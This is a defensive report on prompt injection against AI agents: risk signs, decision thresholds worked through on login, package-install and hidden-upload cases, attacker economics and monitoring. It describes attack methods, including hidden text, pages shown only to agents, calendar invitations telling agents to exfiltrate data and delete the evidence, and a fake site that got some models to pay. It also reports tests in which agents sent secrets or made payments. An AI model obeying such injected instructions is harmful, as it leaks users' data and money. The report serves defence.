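One sign of an instruction's reliability is who controls the part of the page where it appears. Li and colleagues point out that an instruction in a site's official interface is generally more reliable than one in a user review. *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (2026) bases a defence on this difference. A language model uses the page's structure to identify elements that hold other people's text or images, and software masks them when the page loads. The model is prompted to pick small elements, so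 that masking a review doesn't also remove the site's own buttons. Masking could hide useful text, such as a host's check-in instructions on a booking site, and it doesn't help when the site's owner is the attacker.

Hidden text is the sign with the best data. Khodayari and colleagues classed 13,483 of their 15,387 injections, or nearly 88%, as invisible to human visitors. If 1% of harmless instructions were hidden, the likelihood ratio would be 88. If 10% were, it would be about 9. The lower ratio is a safer guess, because honest sites also use invisible text, such as image descriptions for blind users. The study also counted text with a contrast below 4.5 to 1 as hidden, which would include some pale grey text on ordinary sites. Visible text is only weak evidence that an instruction is harmless, since many of the injections Unit 42 found were visible.

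The agent should also consider whether the instruction serves the user's task. *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (2026) argues that every action should trace back to an instruction from an authenticated user. A user who says "follow this recipe" authorises the steps in the recipe, but only within the scope of that request. This check misses text that contains no instructions, such as a product description written to distort how the agent ranks products.

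Requests for secrets, money or concealment are the hardest to put a number on. So few web injections try to steal data that the absence of such a request is almost no evidence that text is safe. The presence of one is stronger evidence of an attack, but legitimate sites routinely ask for passwords, so the agent should worry about a request to send one somewhere it doesn't belong. These requests also raise *L*, so they lower the threshold as well as raising the estimated risk.

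Ho and colleagues discuss similar signs in fraudulent calls. In their example, a supposed chief executive wants a transfer by the end of the day, asks an employee to skip the usual approval and won't let the employee check with the finance chief. They note that urgency and appeals to authority are common in honest business too, and suggest looking for several pressure tactics that appear together and intensify. They consider it an open question how reliably unusual requests and resistance to verification distinguish deceptive calls from honest ones.

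The likelihood ratios in this table are assumptions that an operator should replace with measurements where possible.

| Sign | What researchers have measured | Assumed likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Appears in a review, comment or advertisement | No usable rate | 5 |
| Hidden from human visitors | Nearly 88% of web injections | 10 |
| Tries to replace the user's task | 99% of web injections, in a search for such wording | 100 |
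| Sends secrets or money to someone the user never named | 0.1% of web injections seek data | 20 |
| Tells the agent to keep something from the user | No usable rate | 50 |
| Is a normal step in the user's task | No usable rate | 0.2 |

Multiplying the ratios for the five warning signs gives five million, which is far too high because the signs overlap. Someone who wants to steal a file also has good reason to hide the request and ask for secrecy. Elkan notes that treating related signs as independent usually pushes probabilities too close to 0 or 1 but tends to rank cases correctly. An operator can therefore use the product to rank instructions by how suspicious they are, then choose a cut-off by testing it on labelled examples from the agent's own work. Without such examples, it is safer to count only the strongest of several overlapping signs.

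The agent also shouldn't treat a feature as further evidence if it already defines the group that the starting rate came from. Most of the injections behind the one-in-ten rate are hidden and try to replace the task, so noticing either feature is no reason to raise that rate.

### A login prompt on a shop page

Suppose a user asks an agent to buy something from a named shop, and the checkout page says "Please log in first". If completing the purchase is worth $10 and a stolen account would cost $500, the agent should refuse to log in when the chance that the request is hostile is above one in 51.

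If the agent opened the shop's known address itself, the login prompt is part of the site's own interface and a normal step in the task. There is no measured rate for fake login prompts in this situation, but even a cautious guess of one in 10,000 is about 200 times below the threshold, so the agent should log in.

If the agent reached the page through a link in an email, the starting risk is one in 500. Login pages are a common way to steal passwords. If links to them are ten times as common in malicious emails as in harmless ones, the risk rises to about one in 51, right at the threshold. With a weak filter, it would be closer to one in 18. The agent should ignore the link and open the shop's known address, which takes almost no extra effort and removes most of the risk.

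If the login prompt is in a customer review and gives an address other than the shop's, the agent should ignore it. The shop has its own login page, so the agent doesn't need this one to make the purchase.

### An install command for a days-old package

A user asks an agent to run a stranger's project, and the README includes a command to install a two-day-old package that nobody else seems to use. The starting risk that the package is malicious is 1%. If malicious packages are three times as likely as harmless ones to come with this kind of recommendation, the risk rises to about 3%.

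On a developer's laptop with passwords and access keys, *L* might be $50,000. On average, installing the package would then gain $9.70 and lose $1,500, so the agent shouldn't install it. Even a free scanner with no false alarms would make installation worthwhile only if it missed fewer than one in 155 malicious packages.

The agent has better options. It can look for an established package that does the same job, or ask the user whether they know the publisher. It can also install the package in a disposable container, an isolated environment that contains no secrets and can't reach the user's other systems. If a hostile package could do only $50 of damage there, the threshold would be one in six and the installation would be worth about $8 on average, before the cost of setting up the container. The agent should tell the user why it used a container, because the danger returns if the user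 later runs the project on the laptop.

For an hours-old release of an established package, the risk is at the threshold, so the agent should wait at least a day unless the release fixes an urgent flaw.

### A hidden note asking for a file to be sent elsewhere

An agent summarising a web page finds an invisible instruction to upload a file from the user's computer to another site. The starting probability that the instruction is an injection is one in ten, or odds of 1 to 9. A request to send private data to a stranger multiplies those odds by 20, which raises the probability to about 69%.

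The agent doesn't need that calculation. Uploading the file does nothing for the summary, so *B* is zero and refusing is right whatever the probability. The agent also has no reason to ask the user, since neither answer would improve the summary. One of the prompts tested in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) similarly instructs the model to continue the trusted task when outside content tries to redirect it, and to ask for clarification only if the task itself is unclear. The agent can mention the note when it delivers the summary.

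The case would be harder if the user had asked the agent to submit a form by following the instructions on the page. Sending a file would then be part of the task, so the agent should confirm the destination before uploading anything, especially if the address appears only in hidden text.

### Correlated failures and very large losses

The threshold rule compares averages, which can hide the risk of many agents failing together. Suppose a company runs 10,000 copies of an agent, each with a one in 10,000 chance per day of following a hostile instruction that costs $5,000. If the failures are independent, the company loses about $5,000 on an average day. If all the copies read the same page and react the same way, the average is the same, but the company loses nothing on most days and $50 million in a single day about once every 27 years, which could bankrupt it.

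An operator can limit this risk with rules for the whole group, such as a cap on total payments per hour. It can also let a few agents install a new package a day before the rest. A second copy of the same model is a poor safeguard, because it may make the same mistake.

The rule also goes wrong if the operator averages *p* and *L* separately across agents. *The threshold model revisited* discusses the medical version of this problem, in which probabilities and utilities are not independent. Suppose 99% of agents could lose $100 and face a risk of one in 100,000 per instruction, while 1% could lose $50,000 and attract enough attackers to face a risk of one in 1,000. Multiplying the average risk by the average loss gives an expected loss of about 1.2 cents per instruction. The true figure is about 50 cents, nearly all of it from the 1%. An operator should estimate *p* and *L* for the same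 agent.

Very large losses can dominate *L* even when rare. If one successful attack in 1,000 costs $50 million, those attacks alone add $50,000 to the average loss. If every successful attack cost $50 million, the threshold for a $10 gain would be one in five million. Showing with 95% confidence that a channel is that safe would take about 15 million independently sampled instructions, none of them hostile. No study of instructions comes close to that sample size, so an operator should remove the permission or require separate approval instead of relying on an estimated rate.

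### Can an agent judge its own uncertainty?

The rule needs a probability, which an agent may estimate badly. Lee and See studied a related problem in *Trust in automation*: how people trust the machines they use. Some trust a machine too much and misuse it, like the crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty, who let a faulty navigation system take them off course for 24 hours until the ship ran aground. Paper mill operators who rejected automated controls trusted them too little and lost their benefits.

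Lee and See describe three qualities of well-placed trust, and all of them apply to an agent that reads third-party text. Calibration means that trust matches how reliable the source is. About one in 1,000 of the instructions that an agent rates as a one in 1,000 risk should be hostile. Resolution means that large differences in reliability lead to large differences in trust, so an agent that rates everything as a 5% risk has almost none. Specificity means that trust applies to a particular part of a source or a particular time. An agent with high specificity can trust a library's code but not its outdated README, and can become more cautious on the day a worm starts spreading.

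More suspicion does not necessarily improve the ability to spot problems. Lee and See cite an experiment in which people with a high general tendency to trust automation detected 53.4% of its failures, compared with 18.7% for people with a low tendency. The title of *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* suggests a similar distinction in language models. Prompting an agent to distrust outside text may mainly make it refuse more often, without helping it tell hostile instructions from harmless ones.

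Small probabilities are especially hard to verify. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than one in 5,000 of the instructions an agent considers safe are hostile, an operator would need about 15,000 labelled cases, none of them hostile. An attacker can also distort the estimate through the text of an instruction, for example by claiming that a security team has already approved the command.

The operator should keep the starting values and thresholds in software outside the model. The model can do the easier job of sorting instructions into broad groups, such as "installs an unknown package" or "sends data to a new address". For actions that could do serious damage, the software should choose the group based on the proposed action itself, so that persuasive text on a page can't lead the agent to classify the action as safer than it is.

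## Do measured rates hold when attackers adapt to agents?

Measured rates describe what attackers did when few of them were targeting agents. A rate can stay low for years while attacks on agents are unprofitable, then rise quickly once they become profitable. Public counts could also miss the rise, because a website can show hostile text to agents and a harmless page to everyone else. By July 2026, criminals were selling tools for writing prompt injections, but there is little evidence that the tools are widely used.

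### Attackers respond to what agents do

Attacks can become more common when defenders stop checking for them, because attackers can respond to what defenders do. In *The Abuse of Probability in Political Analysis*, Tsebelis (1989) describes the mistake of treating a rational opponent like the weather, which he calls the Robinson Crusoe fallacy. Someone without an umbrella can decide whether to stay home from the chance of rain alone, but a driver tempted to speed has to consider that the police make choices too.

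The starting values in the previous section assume that the rate of hostile instructions doesn't depend on how agents respond to them. That is reasonable for an operator with a few agents, because attackers won't notice how it sets them up, but much less so for a company whose defaults apply to millions of agents. If such a company let its agents obey every README because hostile READMEs are rare, attackers would have a new reason to write hostile ones.

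### When an attack on agents pays

An attacker who wants money will keep going only if

agents reached × chance that each complies × gain per success > cost of the attack

*Security, Cyber-crime and Scale* (Herley, 2016) applies a similar condition to all cybercrime for profit. The attacker's costs include finding victims and turning access into money, and Herley averages the gain over all attacks, including failed ones.

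In a payment scam that Zscaler documented, hidden text on a fake documentation site told agents to buy a $3 licence key. Suppose that building such a site, pushing it up the search results and collecting the money costs $2,000. Apart from the $3 price, the figures in this table are invented.

| Situation | Agents reached | Share that pay | Income | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 10,000 | 2% | $600 | −$1,400 |
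| Five times as many agents | 50,000 | 2% | $3,000 | $1,000 |
| Agents five times as trusting | 10,000 | 10% | $3,000 | $1,000 |
| Both changes | 50,000 | 10% | $15,000 | $13,000 |
| Five times as many agents, but harder to fool | 50,000 | 0.1% | $150 | −$1,850 |

Wider use or higher default trust alone is enough to make the attack profitable. But better models can more than offset growth in use. If only 0.1% of agents paid, the attacker would need to reach about 667,000 of them to break even.

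The number of such sites could therefore stay near zero while agent use grows, then jump once they become profitable. Herley notes that other criminals can easily spot attacks on large numbers of people, which attracts competition. The trend before a jump would be a poor predictor of how many sites appear afterward.

The condition doesn't cover people who attack for fun, spying or revenge. It also explains little about the injections found on the web so far, since many came from pranksters or from site owners who wanted to keep AI out.

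### Why neither full trust nor constant checking lasts

Economists use inspection games to study offenders and inspectors who respond to each other. Suppose an operator can check an instruction for 50 cents, the check always works, and following a hostile instruction costs $500. Each attempt costs an attacker $1 and earns $10 if the agent doesn't check.

If agents never check, every attempt makes a $9 profit, so attackers send more. If agents always check, attackers give up, and operators are tempted to stop paying for checks that find nothing. The situation is stable only when neither side can gain by changing its behaviour:

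hostile share of instructions = cost of a check / loss = 0.50 / 500 = 1 in 1,000

share of instructions checked = 1 − cost of an attempt / gain = 1 − 1/10 = 90%

The hostile share doesn't depend on the attacker's gain. If that gain fell to $5, operators could reduce checking to 80% of instructions, but one in 1,000 would still be hostile. If a check cost 5 cents instead of 50, the hostile share would fall to one in 10,000. Similarly, in Tsebelis's model of crime, a harsher penalty changes how often the police enforce the law but not how often people break it.

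The exact numbers depend heavily on the form of the game. Bianco, in *Crime and Punishment* (Bianco, Ordeshook and Tsebelis, 1990), objects that the players should meet repeatedly rather than once. Spengler (2012), in *Endogenising Detection in an Asymmetric Penalties Corruption Game*, added an inspector to the game between a briber and an official. In his model, harsher penalties reduce corruption when they apply to officials who return the favour, but increase it when they apply to bribers.

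The game also assumes that attackers know how often agents check and change their attacks in response. Most web injections are fixed text that has been online for months, so attackers don't seem to be adjusting much. Still, the measured rate may be low partly because agents check, and it could rise if an operator took the low rate as a reason to stop checking.

Cavusoglu and Raghunathan's *Configuration of Intrusion Detection Systems* compared setting a detector for a fixed attack probability with using game theory to allow for hackers' responses. Firms usually had lower costs with game theory, because settings based on a fixed probability were often too strict or too lax. However, game theory requires estimates of the firm's and hackers' gains and costs, which are harder to obtain than an attack rate. An operator can reasonably start from the measured rate and then consider how it would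 change if attackers knew the agent's settings.

### Why many possible attacks never happen

Most internet users come to no harm in a given year, although many neglect basic precautions. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011) attributes this to the attackers' costs. An attacker who knows the name of someone's dog may occasionally get into their bank account, but learning the names of a million users' dogs would cost far more than the information is worth.

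Herley distinguishes attacks such as phishing, which take little more effort when the number of targets doubles, from attacks that take effort for each victim. Attackers who must choose their victims face the same base-rate problem as a detector. Suppose one person in 10,000 is worth attacking and the attacker needs one success in every 20 attempts. The attacker needs a sign that is about 500 times as common among good targets as among everyone else. By comparison, in data Herley cites, mammograms gave a positive result about 14.5 times as often for women with cancer as for women without it. In his earlier paper, *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale*, he adds that targeted attacks need wealth to be visible and concentrated among a few people.

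Some predicted attacks have not happened. *When will my PLC support Mirai?* (Dodson, Beresford and Thomas, 2020) tracked more than 10,000 industrial control devices connected to the internet. Researchers had warned about such devices for nearly a decade, and the number of vulnerable ones kept growing, but the large-scale attacks had not happened. Similarly, a demonstration that an agent can be hijacked is weak evidence that criminals will soon hijack agents on a large scale.

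Some of these obstacles are lower for agents, though. A con artist has to win over each victim separately, whereas an attacker can develop one injection and reuse it against every copy of a model. But the developer can block it for every copy with one update, so the attacker may not have long to profit from it.

Researching individual victims is getting cheaper too. Google says attackers have begun to automate their work with AI agents, which lowers the cost of an attack. A program that could look up the names of a million people's dogs for almost nothing would undermine the 2011 argument.

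Turning access into money may remain the hardest part of an attack. Herley notes that banks can reverse most fraudulent transfers, so thieves need intermediaries to move the money on before the bank notices. Attackers can skip that step if the agent has a cryptocurrency wallet, but they gain almost nothing to sell from an agent that can only read public pages. Operators can therefore make attacks less profitable by limiting an agent's permissions, even if they can't make the model more resistant.

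### Hostile text that only agents see

A website can show different content to different visitors, a practice called cloaking. Phishing sites already use it to show security crawlers a harmless page. To target agents, the server checks details such as the visitor's browser settings, network address and signs of automation. If these details match a known agent, the server sends a page with hostile instructions, while people and ordinary crawlers get the normal page.

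*A Whole New World* (Zychlinski, 2025) tested an attack on agents using an internal website that offered programming documentation. When the server detected an agent, it told the agent to prove its identity with a secret key stored on the user's computer. The attack worked on the coding tool Cursor with all three models tested: Claude 4 Sonnet, GPT-5 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The test covered one scenario and used models that are now old, so it shows that the method can work but not how often it would succeed today.

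Agents appear to be easy to recognise. For *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot*, Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues (2026) sent six web agents to test sites between January and May 2026. The researchers could distinguish all six from human visitors and from one another by technical details alone, without analysing their behaviour. They also found that attempts at disguise often made agents easier to spot, which counts against Zychlinski's suggestion that agents vary these details to blend in with people.

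A site that can identify the visiting agent can choose an injection that works on that product. This makes it much easier to find suitable victims, a task Herley considers a major obstacle for attackers.

Public crawls miss cloaked pages, as Khodayari and colleagues acknowledge, so nobody knows how many there are. If there were 99 cloaked pages for every hostile page in the crawl, the rate would rise from one page in 850,000 to one in 8,500. That would still be low for an agent that reads random pages, but attackers would probably also try to get cloaked pages into the results of agents' searches.

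Crawls also miss targeted messages, such as an email to a company's invoice agent. A company could receive such messages every week without affecting the published rates.

Attackers also have reason to choose the channels that agents trust most. Account takeovers exploit a package's good record, and a tool server can change after a user approves it. In the licence-key scam, the attacker repeated the payment demand in structured data, a format that helps search engines interpret a page. Zscaler says some agents may give this data more weight than ordinary page text. If developers let agents trust a channel because its rate of hostile content is low, that rate is more likely to rise.

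### Are criminals switching to agents?

The clearest sign of a change comes from *Notes from Underground*, published in July 2026 by the security company Proofpoint. Proofpoint found criminals on closed forums advertising tools that generate injections for emails, PDF files, calendar invitations and web pages. Subscriptions started at around $150 a month.

One tool hides white text on a white background in an email. Another writes a calendar invitation with instructions for an agent to upload data and then delete the instructions. A sample PDF contains hidden instructions for the agent to send all spreadsheets to an outside address. VirusTotal's scanners found nothing wrong with the PDF, but Proofpoint doubts that agents would process text in the part of the file where the instructions are hidden.

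Such tools could greatly reduce the cost of an attack. If the $150 subscription were the only expense, an attacker who earned $3 each from 2% of the agents they reached would break even at 2,500 agents a month. Delivering the messages and collecting the money would cost extra. The advertisements don't show how many people have bought the tools or whether the tools work.

Proofpoint calls the methods experimental and says most criminals haven't changed their routines to target AI, probably because attacks on people still work well. This assessment is more credible because Proofpoint sells protection and has little reason to play down a new threat.

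The campaigns Zscaler reported show that some attackers have gone beyond advertisements. The group behind the licence-key scam had ten GitHub repositories that linked to similar sites. When Zscaler gave a test agent a payment tool with no spending limit, four of 26 models paid: two older Llama models, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. But the site also asked human visitors to pay, and Zscaler reported no confirmed case of a real user's agent paying.

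The web scans also suggest that attacks are changing gradually. Google, whose own scans showed a 32% rise, expects attacks to become more numerous and sophisticated. Khodayari and colleagues warn that injections adapted to particular agents may replace the fixed text they found.

This looks more like early experimentation than an established criminal business. The low rates measured on the web are probably still roughly right for agents that read public pages and control nothing valuable, but are much less reliable for agents that can make payments or read private files.

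### How to keep a rate up to date

The most useful figure would be the share of agent sessions with a confirmed hostile instruction, broken down by channel and by what the agent is allowed to do. It would cover attacks in email, private documents and cloaked pages, if the system detected them. No major developer appears to publish this figure regularly.

Most operators' agents read too few pages to measure changes in the rate of hostile content on their own. If one page in 850,000 is hostile, an agent that reads 30,000 pages a month would encounter a hostile page about every 28 months, so its operator would take years to notice that the rate had doubled. A developer whose agents read a billion pages a month would expect nearly 1,200 hostile pages and could detect a doubling within the month. Developers could publish these totals without revealing what any user had read.

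Decoy agents could look for content that crawlers miss. Zychlinski proposes agents that raise an alarm when a site tries to make them use or send data they shouldn't. He also suggests crawlers that imitate different kinds of visitor, as a system called PhishParrot already does to expose cloaked phishing sites. A decoy should run the same software as real agents, because a site might detect an imitation and show it a harmless page.

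Decoys would also make attacks less profitable. Herley recommends fake targets, such as bank accounts that exist only to waste criminals' time. In the example with 50,000 agents and a 2% compliance rate, the attacker made $1,000. If half of those agents were decoys that never paid, the attacker would lose $500.

Shared incident records already exist, but their quality varies. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a public monitor of AI incidents. Its entry on the campaigns Zscaler reported, *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026), says that they caused financial losses. Zscaler's report doesn't establish this. The scam's cryptocurrency wallet had received payments, but they were larger than the price on the site and may have come from earlier attacks. The entry's summary is labelled as AI-generated. A useful record would separate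 attempts, successful hijackings and confirmed losses, and link each to its evidence.

Repeat scans, like Google's, are the only monitoring that clearly exists for web injections. The archived pages that Khodayari and colleagues checked can't show growth, because they leave out pages whose owners had removed an injection before October 2025. In a good series of scans, researchers would publish the number of pages searched and injections confirmed each time. They would keep one fixed list of search phrases for comparison and count newly discovered phrases separately.

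Even monthly scans would be too slow to catch some changes. A worm can spread through a package registry in days, and a bulk upload can fill a skill marketplace overnight. Operators should be able to tighten a default as soon as a registry or security company reports a campaign, and should relax it only after new counts show that the campaign has ended.
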